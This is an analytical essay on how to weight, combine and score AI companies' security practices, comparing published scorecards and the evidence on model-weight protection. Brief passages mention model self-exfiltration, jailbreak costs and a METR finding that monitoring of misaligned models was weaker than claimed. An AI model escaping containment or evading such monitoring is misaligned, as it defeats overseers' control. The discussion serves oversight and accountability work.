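| Anthropic | 3% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 5% | 21% |
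| OpenAI | 0% | 17% |
| Meta | 0% | 5% |
| xAI | 0% | 3% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 3% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 1% |

A geometric mean would give the bottom five companies a score of zero, so OpenAI and DeepSeek would tie. It would also cut Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind from 6 points to less than 1 (about 15.1 to 14.4). That lead would depend heavily on whether a security score was 3% or 5%, a distinction that published evidence can hardly support.

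A minimum requirement is simpler. The grader decides what every company must achieve, and a company that falls short can't make up for it with strengths elsewhere. In the example, the result depends on where the grader sets the minimum.

| Minimum score in every group | Companies that meet it |
|---|---|
| 30 | A, B and C |
| 40 | A and B |
| 50 | B |
| 65 | None |

A minimum standard should name particular practices, because a round-number score such as 50 is hard to defend. For instance, a company might have to restrict staff access to unreleased model weights and accept reports of severe jailbreaks from the public. The grader can show in a separate column whether each company meets the minimum, and rank any company that doesn't below all those that do.

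A minimum standard can also show that every company is unsafe, which a ranking can't do because it always has a winner. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* presents both a ranking of the safeguards on frontier models and a minimum standard for all of them. The researchers estimated what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help from each model with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. They found the cost alarmingly low for two of the four models, and readers need to know that however the models rank.

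The *Handbook* also covers methods that compare companies in pairs and use only the order of their scores. With equal weights, C beats both A and B because it outscores each of them in two of the three groups. But these methods ignore the size of each gap, so C would still win if its security score fell to zero. They would be of little use to a grader who worries about severe weaknesses.

A weighted sum with minimum scores on a few named criteria is the best choice for most security scorecards. Readers can check the arithmetic by hand, and a company that misses a minimum can see what to fix.

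### Why a scoring weight isn't the same as influence

AI Lab Watch gave security 12% of the total weight, but security accounted for almost none of the differences between the companies' total scores. Security scores ranged from 0% to 5%, so they could separate two companies by at most 0.6 points (0.12 × 5). Scores for boosting safety research, which had a weight of 14%, ranged from 0% to 68% and could separate two companies by up to 9.5 points. Google DeepMind scored higher than Anthropic on security, but security would need nearly 80% of the total weight for DeepMind to take first place.

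The 12% weight could still be right, since a company that did everything in the category would have gained nearly 12 points. A category's weight limits how much a company can gain from it, but the category's influence on the ranking also depends on how much companies' scores in it differ.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, propose measuring an indicator's influence on the totals by its "main effect", the share of the variation in the totals that would disappear, on average, if that indicator were fixed at a single value. When the relation between the indicator and the total is a straight line, the main effect equals the square of their correlation.

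They illustrate this with a university dean who gives equal weights to publications, teaching and administrative work. In one case the three scores are unrelated, but publications have seven times the variance of each of the others. The main effect is then 0.78 for publications and 0.02 for each of the others, so publications almost entirely determine the ranking.

In another case the three scores vary equally, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7. The main effect is then 0.66 for each of those two and 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts nearly three times as much as research, even though the formula gives them equal weight.

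Real indices have the same problem. Paruolo and colleagues examined six, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that the stated scoring weights hardly ever matched the main effects. In most cases, no set of scoring weights could have given the indicators their intended influence, because the indicators were too closely related.

Main effects are unreliable for a table of three or even nine companies. Multiplying each gap in scores by its scoring weight is more useful. Under equal scoring weights, A's 60-point lead over C on security process is worth 20 points of the total, while C's leads of 30 and 35 points in the other groups are worth 10 and 11.7. C therefore wins by 1.7 points, even though the largest gap between the two companies is A's lead on security process.

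Rescaling every indicator to the same spread would often be a mistake in a security scorecard, even though it would even out some of the differences in influence. It would stretch AI Lab Watch's security scores of 0% to 5% until they mattered about as much as research scores of 0% to 68%, so companies that had all done almost nothing would look very different. The scale would also shift whenever a company joined the table, making scores harder to compare from year to year.

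If two indicators measure nearly the same thing, the scorecard counts it twice. In the model list, a company that pays the public for reports of cybersecurity vulnerabilities must also accept such reports, so it earns two points where a company with an unpaid programme earns one. A grader who wants payment to count for less than acceptance should give it a smaller weight.

A high correlation alone doesn't justify dropping an indicator. The *Handbook* describes an index of firms' readiness for online business in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but the two could still represent different steps in adopting the technology. Likewise, companies that promise to acknowledge reports within a set time may usually promise a set time for assessing them too, but a reporter benefits from each promise separately.

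### How published scorecards weight security

The share that security gets varies widely between published scorecards. Some of them were never meant to measure it.

| Scorecard | How it sets scoring weights | Share for security |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Six equal domains; reviewers use their own judgement within each | No security domain; bug bounties would carry 2.8% if indicators within a domain were equal |
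| Wang and colleagues | 30 equal indicators | 16.7% |
| SaferAI | Four equal dimensions; the researchers' judgement within each | 4.4% for containment measures |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | The author's judgement | 12% |
| RiskRubric, June 2026 revision | Published scoring weights, with adjustments for the type of service | 20%, down from 25% |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July on 37 indicators across six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence and gave each company one letter grade per domain, though not every expert graded every domain. They could give more weight to the indicators they considered most important. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

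| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Letter grades leave out some useful detail. An A+ is worth 4.3, a C+ is worth 2.3 and a C is worth 2.0. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and Google DeepMind kept its C by 0.01, so both companies got a C even though their scores differed by almost the full gap between a C and a C+.

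None of the domains covers security, partly because companies rarely disclose how they protect model weights. The indicator closest to vulnerability reporting covers bug bounties for flaws in a model's behaviour, and is one of six in the risk assessment domain. If reviewers weighted the six equally, this indicator would make up a sixth of a sixth of the total score, or 2.8%. Moving from an F to an A+ on it would raise a company's overall score by only 0.12 points, which is less than every gap between neighbours in the table except the one between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The index is therefore nearly useless for learning how a company handles reports of flaws, although it may be a good guide to other things.

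Wang and colleagues had to choose between weighting their 30 indicators equally and weighting their eight commitments equally. Five indicators concern the two security commitments, so security gets 16.7% of the total when indicators have equal weight. It would get 25% if commitments had equal weight. A company that failed every security indicator but passed everything else would score 83.3% under the first method and 75% under the second.

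The change would affect individual indicators even more. Each of the two bounty indicators now carries 3.3% of the total, but would carry 6.25% if commitments were weighted equally. Each of the seven public reporting indicators would fall from 3.3% to 1.8%. Weighting commitments equally seems slightly better here, because the companies signed eight commitments and the number of indicators for each one depended on its wording.

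SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, uses much more elaborate weights. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria, which correspond to indicators in a security scorecard. The criteria fall into four dimensions that count for 25% each, and the researchers set the weights within each dimension by judging importance.

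The criteria closest to security cover containment measures, which stop people from stealing a model and stop the model from copying itself out. They make up 35% of the part on putting safeguards in place, which is 50% of the risk treatment dimension, which is 25% of the total, so they count for 4.4% of the total score. Thresholds for when containment must become stronger count for another 1.7%, in a different dimension.

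| Company | Overall score | Containment measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 40% |
| G42 | 24% | 34% |
| Meta | 21% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 49% |
| Amazon | 18% | 74% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 30% |
| Magic | 11% | 6% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 19% |

Amazon has by far the best containment score but only 18% overall, because its 34-point lead over Anthropic on containment adds only 1.5 points to the total. The containment score is therefore a better guide than the overall score for readers concerned about the theft of model weights. Both scores rate written commitments, and a company's actual protection may be better or worse. SaferAI also helped to write the policy of G42, which came third.

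SaferAI also takes the higher of two scores for containment, which a weighted sum can't do. One score is for describing the containment measures and giving evidence that they are sufficient, and the other is for having a strong process for outsiders to verify them. Taking the higher score is sensible when two practices achieve the same goal, because adding the scores would penalise a company for choosing one good method over the other.

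Stein-Perlman set AI Lab Watch's scoring weights by considering how important each item was for safety and how much the available evidence revealed about it, and called them "largely judgment calls". Reducing a scoring weight because the evidence is poor makes the total more reliable, but it also lets an industry lower the scoring weight of security by disclosing little. The *Handbook* warns that favouring indicators with good data can bias an index toward whatever is easy to measure. It would be clearer to set scoring weights by importance and report the quality of the evidence separately.

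RiskRubric, from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, rates AI products, not companies. It began with models in 2025. Catteddu (2026) announced in *RiskRubric Updates* that the ratings would also cover agents and the servers that connect models to tools, and that the scoring weights would change.

| Pillar | Old scoring weight | New scoring weight |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 25% | 20% |
| Reliability and privacy, each | 20% | 16% |
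| Transparency and safety, each | 15% | 16% |
| Excessive agency | None | 16% |
| Reputation | 5% | Removed |

Excessive agency concerns whether a product stays within the limits of its task, which matters more now that AI products act on their own. It replaces reputation, which mixed the vendor's track record with the model's behaviour. Adding one and dropping the other are both reasonable, but scores from before and after the change aren't comparable. A product that scores 80 on every old pillar and 40 on excessive agency would fall from 80 to 73.6 without changing. Tracking a product over time therefore requires recalculating its old score with the new weights, which means testing the earlier version for excessive agency.

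### Who should choose the scoring weights

The best argument for leaving scoring weights to experts is that no fixed set of weights suits every case. A company might technically meet an indicator with a bug bounty that nobody can join, and an expert can give that bounty little credit. Experts can also recognise when one missing control makes several others pointless. If any employee can copy the model weights, an excellent system for keeping outsiders away is worth much less.

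But discretion makes the result harder to reproduce. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that letting experts weight indicators as they choose can make their grades less consistent. It also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means the reviewers agreed or is the average of a B and a D.

The choice of reviewers can then decide the ranking. Suppose one reviewer weights the example 50-25-25 and another weights it 25-50-25. Averaging their totals puts A first with 61.3, ahead of B with 60 and C with 58.8. If a third reviewer with weights of 25-25-50 joins the panel, C moves from last to first with 61.7, even though nobody has changed their mind or found new evidence.

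Experts can avoid much of this by agreeing on weights before they see any scores. In a budget allocation, each expert distributes 100 points among the indicators, and the grader averages the results. According to the *Handbook*, this works for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because people struggle to compare more than that. For the 17 indicators in the model list, experts could first divide the points among the three groups and then among the indicators in each group. They should also publish their reasons, so that a reader who disagrees with one can change the corresponding weight.

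Equal scoring weights are easier to explain and harder to rig, because a grader who wants a particular company to win has fewer numbers to adjust. But they are still a choice, and they can hide that nobody has thought about what matters. Publishing a severity scale is unlikely to protect people as much as restricting access to model weights, yet equal scoring weights count them the same. They also move the argument to the list of indicators, since a grader can double a topic's influence by splitting it in two.

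Letting readers set the weights suits a scorecard with several audiences. A buyer, a regulator and a researcher can each enter their own priorities, so the grader doesn't have to present one ranking as right for all of them. The reviewers in the 2023 Cambridge-led scorecard offered a partial version of this, a spreadsheet in which readers could try other scores.

Many readers will never open the spreadsheet, so the default ranking still matters most. Companies will also use whichever settings favour them. The *Handbook* describes a method called "benefit of the doubt", in which each country in an index gets its own weights. Giving A, B and C their most favourable weights would put all three first, and each could advertise the result.

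Some readers would rather have no overall number. One commenter on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a forum post announcing the 2025 version of AI Lab Watch, called the percentages silly and asked what a score of 37% meant. Stein-Perlman wasn't entirely happy with the numbers either, but argued that they conveyed information that more cautious alternatives would lose. One of the site's designers added that the numbers helped readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a mass of text.

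A total score of 37% has no clear meaning when it combines a dozen different practices, but a column of scores for one practice can quickly show readers which companies to read about. This is a reason to display group scores more prominently than the total on a security scorecard. If there has to be a total, equal weights for the groups are a good default. Experts can set the minimums, and readers can change the rest.

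### Showing how much the ranking depends on the scoring weights

A grader can try many sets of scoring weights and count how often each company wins, rather than argue over one set. With three groups, a spreadsheet can test all 5,151 combinations of whole percentages, from 100-0-0 to 0-0-100. With more groups, it is easier to draw 10,000 sets at random. For the example, treating all possible weights as equally likely gives these shares of wins.

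| Company | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 6% | 53% |
| B | 4% | 88% | 8% |
| C | 56% | 6% | 39% |

The grader could report that C ranks first under 56% of possible scoring weights, A under 40% and B under 4%. This is more honest than announcing only that C won. Readers can also see that A and C are usually either first or last, while B is nearly always second. A rank range, which gives only the best and worst places a company can reach, would be "1 to 3" for all three companies and would not distinguish them. Ranges are more useful in longer tables, where a company might stay between fourth and sixth whatever the scoring weights.

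These shares include absurd cases, such as putting 98% of the total weight on response, and they depend on how the grader samples the possible weights. They aren't probabilities that a company is the most secure. The *Handbook* describes drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each indicator and dividing each number by their sum. That method produces balanced sets of weights more often than lopsided ones, and gives A 44%, B 4% and C 52%.

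The formula can matter more than the sampling.

| Method | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, all scoring weights | 40% | 4% | 56% |
| Weighted sum, at least 20% on each group | 38% | 1% | 61% |
| Geometric mean, all scoring weights | 34% | 20% | 46% |

Ruling out extreme scoring weights barely changes the results, but switching to the geometric mean multiplies B's share by five. A grader who varied only the scoring weights would have dismissed B too quickly. The *Handbook* recommends also testing other choices, including which indicators to use and how to handle errors in the data. For example, dropping the response group and weighting the other two equally would put A first with 65, followed by B with 60 and C with 50.

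The same kind of test can show which published rankings would change if the weights shifted slightly. SaferAI's ratings weight four dimensions at 25% each, and Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point. If risk identification and risk analysis were weighted at 30% each, and risk treatment and governance at 20% each, OpenAI would lead by 32.6% to 32.1%. Nobody could say with confidence that the first set of weights is better than the second, so the two companies are effectively tied.

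Anthropic's first place in the Future of Life Institute's index depends much less on the weights. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains. OpenAI leads only in risk assessment, where both have a C+ and their scores can differ by at most 0.4 points. If the other domains were weighted equally, risk assessment would need more than half of the total weight for OpenAI to overtake Anthropic. Google DeepMind doesn't have a better grade than Anthropic in any domain.

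## Comparing companies that disclose different amounts

Combining scores is harder when some of them are missing. A low score can mean that a company lacks a practice, or that it has the practice but has published nothing about it. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats to its models. At least one of the other 15, which included Microsoft and Google, probably has such a programme but hasn't disclosed it.

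### Two firms in no clear order

Suppose a scorecard has ten indicators. Firm X has published evidence on six of them and meets five. Firm Y has published evidence on all ten and meets six.

| Treatment of silence | Firm X | Firm Y | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 5 of 10 = 50% | 6 of 10 = 60% | Y |
| Leave it out | 5 of 6 = 83% | 6 of 10 = 60% | X |
| Show the possible range | 50% to 90% | 60% | Unknown |

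X could meet anywhere from none to all four of the practices it hasn't disclosed. It ties with Y if it meets one and leads if it meets two or more. The more likely order therefore depends on how likely X is to have each undisclosed practice.

| Chance that X meets each undisclosed practice | X ahead | Tie | Y ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83%, the same as for its disclosed practices | 98% | 2% | Under 1% |
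| 50% | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| 25% | 26% | 42% | 32% |
| 10% | 5% | 29% | 66% |

Excluding undisclosed practices from the total amounts to making the assumption in the table's top row. That is generous, because companies tend to publish what makes them look good. The table also treats the four practices as independent, and they may not be. X may meet none of them if it has neglected security, or all of them if it is silent because its lawyers forbid any comment on security.

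Leaving undisclosed items out of the score also lets a company raise its score by hiding failures. If X deleted the page that reveals its one failure, its score would rise from 83% to 100%. Counting undisclosed items as failures prevents this, but it gives X no reason to admit a failure, since the item scores zero either way.

Comparing the firms only on the six practices both disclose doesn't settle which one ranks higher either. If Y meets all four practices that X doesn't disclose, it meets only two of the other six, and X leads 5 to 2. If all of Y's failures are among those four, Y leads 6 to 5.

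The range best reflects the uncertainty, but it can be too wide to use because companies rarely announce that they lack a practice. In Wang and colleagues' results, OpenAI showed evidence for two of the three indicators on model-weight security and Meta showed none. If companies might have the practices for which they showed no evidence, OpenAI's range is 67% to 100% and Meta's is 0% to 100%, so even these two can't be ranked with certainty. Ranges become useful when companies answer direct questions, because each "no" lowers the upper end.

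### Why companies stay silent

The best reason for a company to stay silent is to protect its defences. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, accepts in its study of securing model weights that companies have security information they can't responsibly share with outsiders. This is a stronger reason to withhold details than to say nothing. A thief could use a description of how an alarm works, but would learn little from confirmation that the company has one.

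Legal liability is a weaker reason. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that it keeps companies from answering jailbreak reports. They point out that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then retreated after a public backlash. OpenAI evidently cared about liability, but its testimony doesn't show that liability explains why a company stayed silent in any particular case. Fear of being sued would also apply mainly to records of flaws, such as a list of known, unfixed jailbreaks. It wouldn't explain why a company publishes no contact address.

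Confidentiality agreements also keep some evidence from graders. Anthropic's bounty for model flaws bars participants from revealing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". Under OpenAI's equivalent terms, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA". These terms restrict researchers, but they don't stop either company from publishing how many valid reports it received and how long it took to fix them, so they don't excuse a company for leaving those figures out.

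Such agreements can also make a closed programme look better than an open one. Suppose two companies each mishandle ten jailbreak reports, one through a public channel and the other under a confidentiality agreement. A grader who searches for researchers' accounts may find ten complaints about the first and none about the second. When such an agreement applies, the grader should treat a lack of complaints as missing evidence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements that cover harmful outputs and full prompts but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, which would give graders accounts to count.

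A company may not have the authority to publish some information. Wang and colleagues mention information that companies have shared with governments or with one another. A grader can still ask whether such a sharing arrangement exists.

Regulation and local custom also affect what companies publish. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes the AI Agent Index, which collected information on 30 AI agents up to the end of 2025. Only one of the five Chinese agents had any published safety framework or compliance standard. Chinese developers may do less about safety, or they may deal with regulators and see less point in publishing for outsiders.

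Some companies also don't disclose a practice because they don't have it. The index found no public information for 198 of its 1,350 fields, or 15%. The share was much higher for safety fields, at 64% for browser agents, 63% for business agents and 43% for chat agents. Developers disclosed far more about what their agents could do. The need to protect defences can't explain all the missing safety information, because the safety fields include whether anyone outside the company has tested the agent and whether it has a bug bounty.

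A grader often doesn't need to know why a company is silent, because many practices work only if outsiders know about them. An unannounced safe harbour doesn't reassure researchers, and they can't use a reporting channel they can't find. About 13 of the 17 indicators in the model list are like this, so silence on them counts as a failure. Silence is ambiguous for the other four: restricting staff access to model weights, detecting insider threats, telling reporters the outcome and forwarding reports to a supplier. Reporters and suppliers could provide evidence on the last two, so the first two, which concern model weights, are the hardest to score.

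### How published scorecards handle silence

Wang and colleagues gave companies a score of zero where they had disclosed nothing. They defended this on the grounds that the White House commitments were prominent and public, and that the companies had said they supported transparency. They also conceded that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without disclosing it.

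The defence works well if the scores measure how far the public can hold companies to their promises. It works less well for the paper's claim of "systemically poor performance" on model-weight security. The scores show only that most companies published little about how they protect their weights, but readers will probably take the claim to mean that the weights are poorly protected.

The Future of Life Institute handled the same gap differently in its July 2026 index. It says it can't assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. The index instead looks at how companies assess their models' cybersecurity risks. This avoids penalizing companies for silence, but it is a poor substitute, because a company could thoroughly test whether its model helps hackers while storing the weights on a badly protected server.

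The institute also sent companies a 35-question survey in April, about six weeks before its evidence cut-off. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had responded for every earlier edition.

The five companies that replied to the survey took the top five places, with an average score of 1.83 compared with 0.58 for the others. If replying had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be under 1%. Companies with better practices may be more willing to fill in a survey, or the survey may have earned them credit that their rivals missed. Both probably contributed. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the same edition, and because it didn't reply, it is harder to know how much its practices had worsened.

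Replying to the survey is also one of ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. If reviewers weighted those ten equally, it would make up a sixtieth of the total score, and raising its mark from an F to an A+ would add 0.07 points. Alibaba Cloud trailed Z.ai by only 0.01, so it might have overtaken Z.ai just by returning the survey, whatever its answers. A grader should count a reply towards a mark for disclosure but not towards any mark for security practice.

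A survey collects more claims from companies but doesn't verify them. The institute says it has to assume that companies' official reports are true. Survey answers are still useful because they can include a plain "no", which companies seldom publish.

To make comparisons across countries fairer, the institute gives its reviewers a short guide to Chinese regulation in each domain, covering binding laws, local rules, voluntary standards, drafts and policy guidance. It wants reviewers to judge Chinese companies within the system they operate in, because American and European assumptions favour companies that govern themselves and publish documents about it.

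The guide seems to have affected the ratings. The institute writes that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment, since none of them has published a safety framework. Counting legal requirements corrects one bias but may introduce another, because a law that requires a practice isn't evidence that a company follows it. The same applies in California, where a state law requires developers to report incidents on time but doesn't show that they all do. A scorecard could list legal duties in a separate column for companies in every country and award points only for evidence of compliance.

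### Passing companies on practices that don't apply

An empty cell may also mean that the practice is irrelevant to the company. Wang and colleagues passed eight companies on watermarking by default because their models did not produce audio or images. Watermarking had the highest average of the eight commitments, at 92.2%, and 14 of the 16 companies got full marks. The average was about 84% for the eight companies whose models did produce audio or images.

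Leaving an inapplicable indicator out of the total is not equivalent to passing it. These are the results for Google and Adobe, which make image models, and for three companies that passed all four watermarking indicators by default.

| Company | Default passes counted | Inapplicable indicators left out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 of 30 = 80.0% | 20 of 26 = 76.9% |
| Google | 23 of 30 = 76.7% | 23 of 30 = 76.7% |
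| Cohere | 13 of 30 = 43.3% | 9 of 26 = 34.6% |
| Adobe | 11 of 30 = 36.7% | 11 of 30 = 36.7% |
| Scale AI | 11 of 30 = 36.7% | 7 of 26 = 26.9% |

Without the default passes, Anthropic's lead over Google almost disappears and Adobe overtakes Cohere. Cohere received its four watermarking points by default because it doesn't generate images, while Adobe had to work for the same four points.

Default passes raise low scores the most, and they add nothing to the score of a company that already passes every applicable indicator. The four default passes raised Scale AI's score by 9.7 percentage points but Anthropic's by only 3.1, because Anthropic already passed most of the indicators that applied to it.

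The fairest treatment is to leave out indicators that don't apply to a company and show how many indicators each score covers. Scores of 7 out of 26 and 11 out of 30 don't cover quite the same things, but neither includes points for work that nobody did. The grader should decide which indicators apply before scoring and require a reason from any company that asks for an exemption.

### What evidence on model weights would look like

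Since the two indicators on model weights are the hardest to score, graders need to know what evidence to ask for. RAND's five security levels are a good starting point. Each level describes the attackers a company's defences should usually be able to stop. The last column below is a suggestion for graders and isn't part of RAND's scheme.

| Level | Attackers | Evidence a grader could ask for |
|---|---|---|
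| 1 | Amateurs | A recent outside audit of basic security that covers the systems holding the weights |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | A penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in and reach the weights |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | A test in which a trusted employee tries to copy the weights out |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking organisations or their equals | A long simulated attack by a large expert team |
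| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations | Testing by a government with access to secret information about such attacks |

A level is more informative than a list of controls because it specifies the threat. "Restricts staff access to weights" could describe defences that would stop an amateur but not a bribed engineer. RAND notes that staff don't need to read all of a model's weights for most work, so a company can require them to use an interface that resists copying. An assessor can test that interface. Frontier models also take up terabytes of storage, so a theft is easier to spot. The assessor could try to send out a dummy file of the same size and see whether anyone notices.

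RAND's levels have limits as a scoring scale. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, who sometimes disagreed significantly, and they describe their categories of attacker as thresholds along a continuum. They also included some advanced attacks that experts vouched for without public evidence. An ordinary auditor can't confirm that a company would stop an attack that only governments know about, so graders should be very sceptical of any public claim to have reached level 5. RAND looked only at preventing the weights from being stolen or copied, so a high level wouldn't mean that a model resists jailbreaks.

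A company could publish much of this evidence safely.

| Safe to publish | Better shown only to an assessor |
|---|---|
| The level the company aims for and the models it applies to | Where the company stores the weights |
| The date of the last outside test and who carried it out | Weaknesses that the test found and the company hasn't fixed |
| Roughly how many employees can read the full weights | Their names and roles |
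| Whether the company monitors attempts to copy the weights | What triggers an alarm |

The main objection is that a company which admits to reaching only level 2 would be telling criminals that it can't stop them. This worry is reasonable while the weakness remains unfixed, so the company could show the result to an assessor and publish it after improving its defences. In the meantime, a scorecard could record that an outside test took place without giving the result. The company could still say whether it limits access to its weights at all.

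### Separate marks for disclosure and practice

A grader can avoid much of the confusion by giving each company one mark for how much it discloses and another for what the evidence shows about its practices. Firm X would get 6 out of 10 for disclosure and a range of 50% to 90% for practice. Firm Y would get 10 out of 10 for disclosure and 60% for practice. Readers could then see that Y discloses more and that nobody outside X knows which company is more secure.

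This also gives companies a reason to admit failures. If X revealed that it lacked one of the four undisclosed practices, its disclosure mark would rise to 7 and its lowest possible practice score would stay at 50%.

Calculating the range requires a rule for each kind of missing evidence. In the table below, the main score is the bottom of the range and the best case is the top.

| What the grader finds | Main score | Best case |
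|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the company meets the criterion | Pass | Pass |
| Evidence that it doesn't, including its own admission | Fail | Fail |
| Silence on a practice that works only if outsiders know about it | Fail | Fail |
| Silence on any other practice | Fail | Pass |
| Secret details that an independent reviewer has seen and found sufficient | Pass | Pass |
| Secret details that no independent reviewer has seen | Fail | Pass |
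| A practice that doesn't apply | Left out | Left out |

The main score treats a company's silence much as Wang and colleagues did, which keeps pressure on companies to publish. Comparing it with the best-case score shows how much of a low score is due to missing evidence. Before recording a company as silent, the grader should ask it a yes-or-no question and allow several weeks for an answer.

Separate marks can't reveal whether X actually has the other practices. For that, someone has to look at evidence that X won't publish.

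### Confidential review

A company can show its private evidence to an independent reviewer, who publishes a conclusion. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done several such reviews for Anthropic, and in one of them the private evidence counted against the company.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which the company's models pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR used the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low,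 but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

The monitoring is meant to catch misbehaviour by Anthropic's own models, so the finding shouldn't affect a mark for protection against theft. It should still worry any grader who assumes that what a company withholds is better than what it publishes. However, it is only one case, from a fairly light review that relied entirely on Anthropic's own report.

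The terms of a review determine how far readers can trust it. Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions in response to its feedback. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing an unflattering finding to be published, but a grader shouldn't rely on every company to do the same. If companies veto bad reviews, the published ones will be misleadingly favourable.

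Anthropic has since loosened its terms. On 15 October 2026, it announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

More access didn't bring more public evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a plausible reason for hiding research methods, but it would rarely apply to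 security. For example, knowing how many of Anthropic's staff can read its model weights wouldn't help a rival build a better model.

METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A grader should insist on similar rights before accepting any confidential finding, so that readers can at least learn how much evidence they can't see.

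Reviewers also need the freedom to disagree. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low in mid-July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

When only some companies agree to confidential review, a scorecard can reward those that refuse. Suppose two companies earn the same mark for monitoring based on public evidence. If one lets in a reviewer who finds weaknesses, its mark falls, while the other keeps its mark because no reviewer has checked its monitoring. To avoid this, a scorecard can reserve marks above the middle of the scale for practices that an outsider has checked.

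Reviewing several companies at once is better still. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It came from a pilot exercise that assessed all four companies over the same month. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the four had withheld anything important to its conclusions. A grader could assess model-weight security the same way, with one team asking every company the same questions.

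### Outside audits

An audit can go further than a review of documents because auditors can inspect the systems themselves, interview staff and choose which records to examine. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now promised to hire auditors. They agreed to deadlines with the US government in December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

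| Due by | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check compliance |

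The commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. All six companies could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. In January, a grader could record which companies had hired one, but shouldn't yet give any points for security practice.

The points should wait until the companies or their auditors publish a few basic facts:

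- who the auditor is, and whether it has other business with the company
- which systems it examined, and whether these included the ones that hold the model weights
- which standard it used
- what it concluded, and what the company kept from it

The auditor's other business matters because the company pays for the audit. In its latest survey, the Future of Life Institute asks companies about their financial ties, governance ties and commercial relationships with outside evaluators, and a security scorecard could use the same questions. The audit's scope matters too, because an audit of "model safety" might cover dangerous outputs but not theft, or omit the reporting channel and the speed of fixes.

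The choice of companies could also skew a ranking. The six companies include five of the nine in the institute's index, counting xAI as part of SpaceX. If a scorecard gave a point for having an auditor under this agreement, the other four (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) could not earn it. The criterion should accept any independent audit of comparable quality, wherever the company is based.

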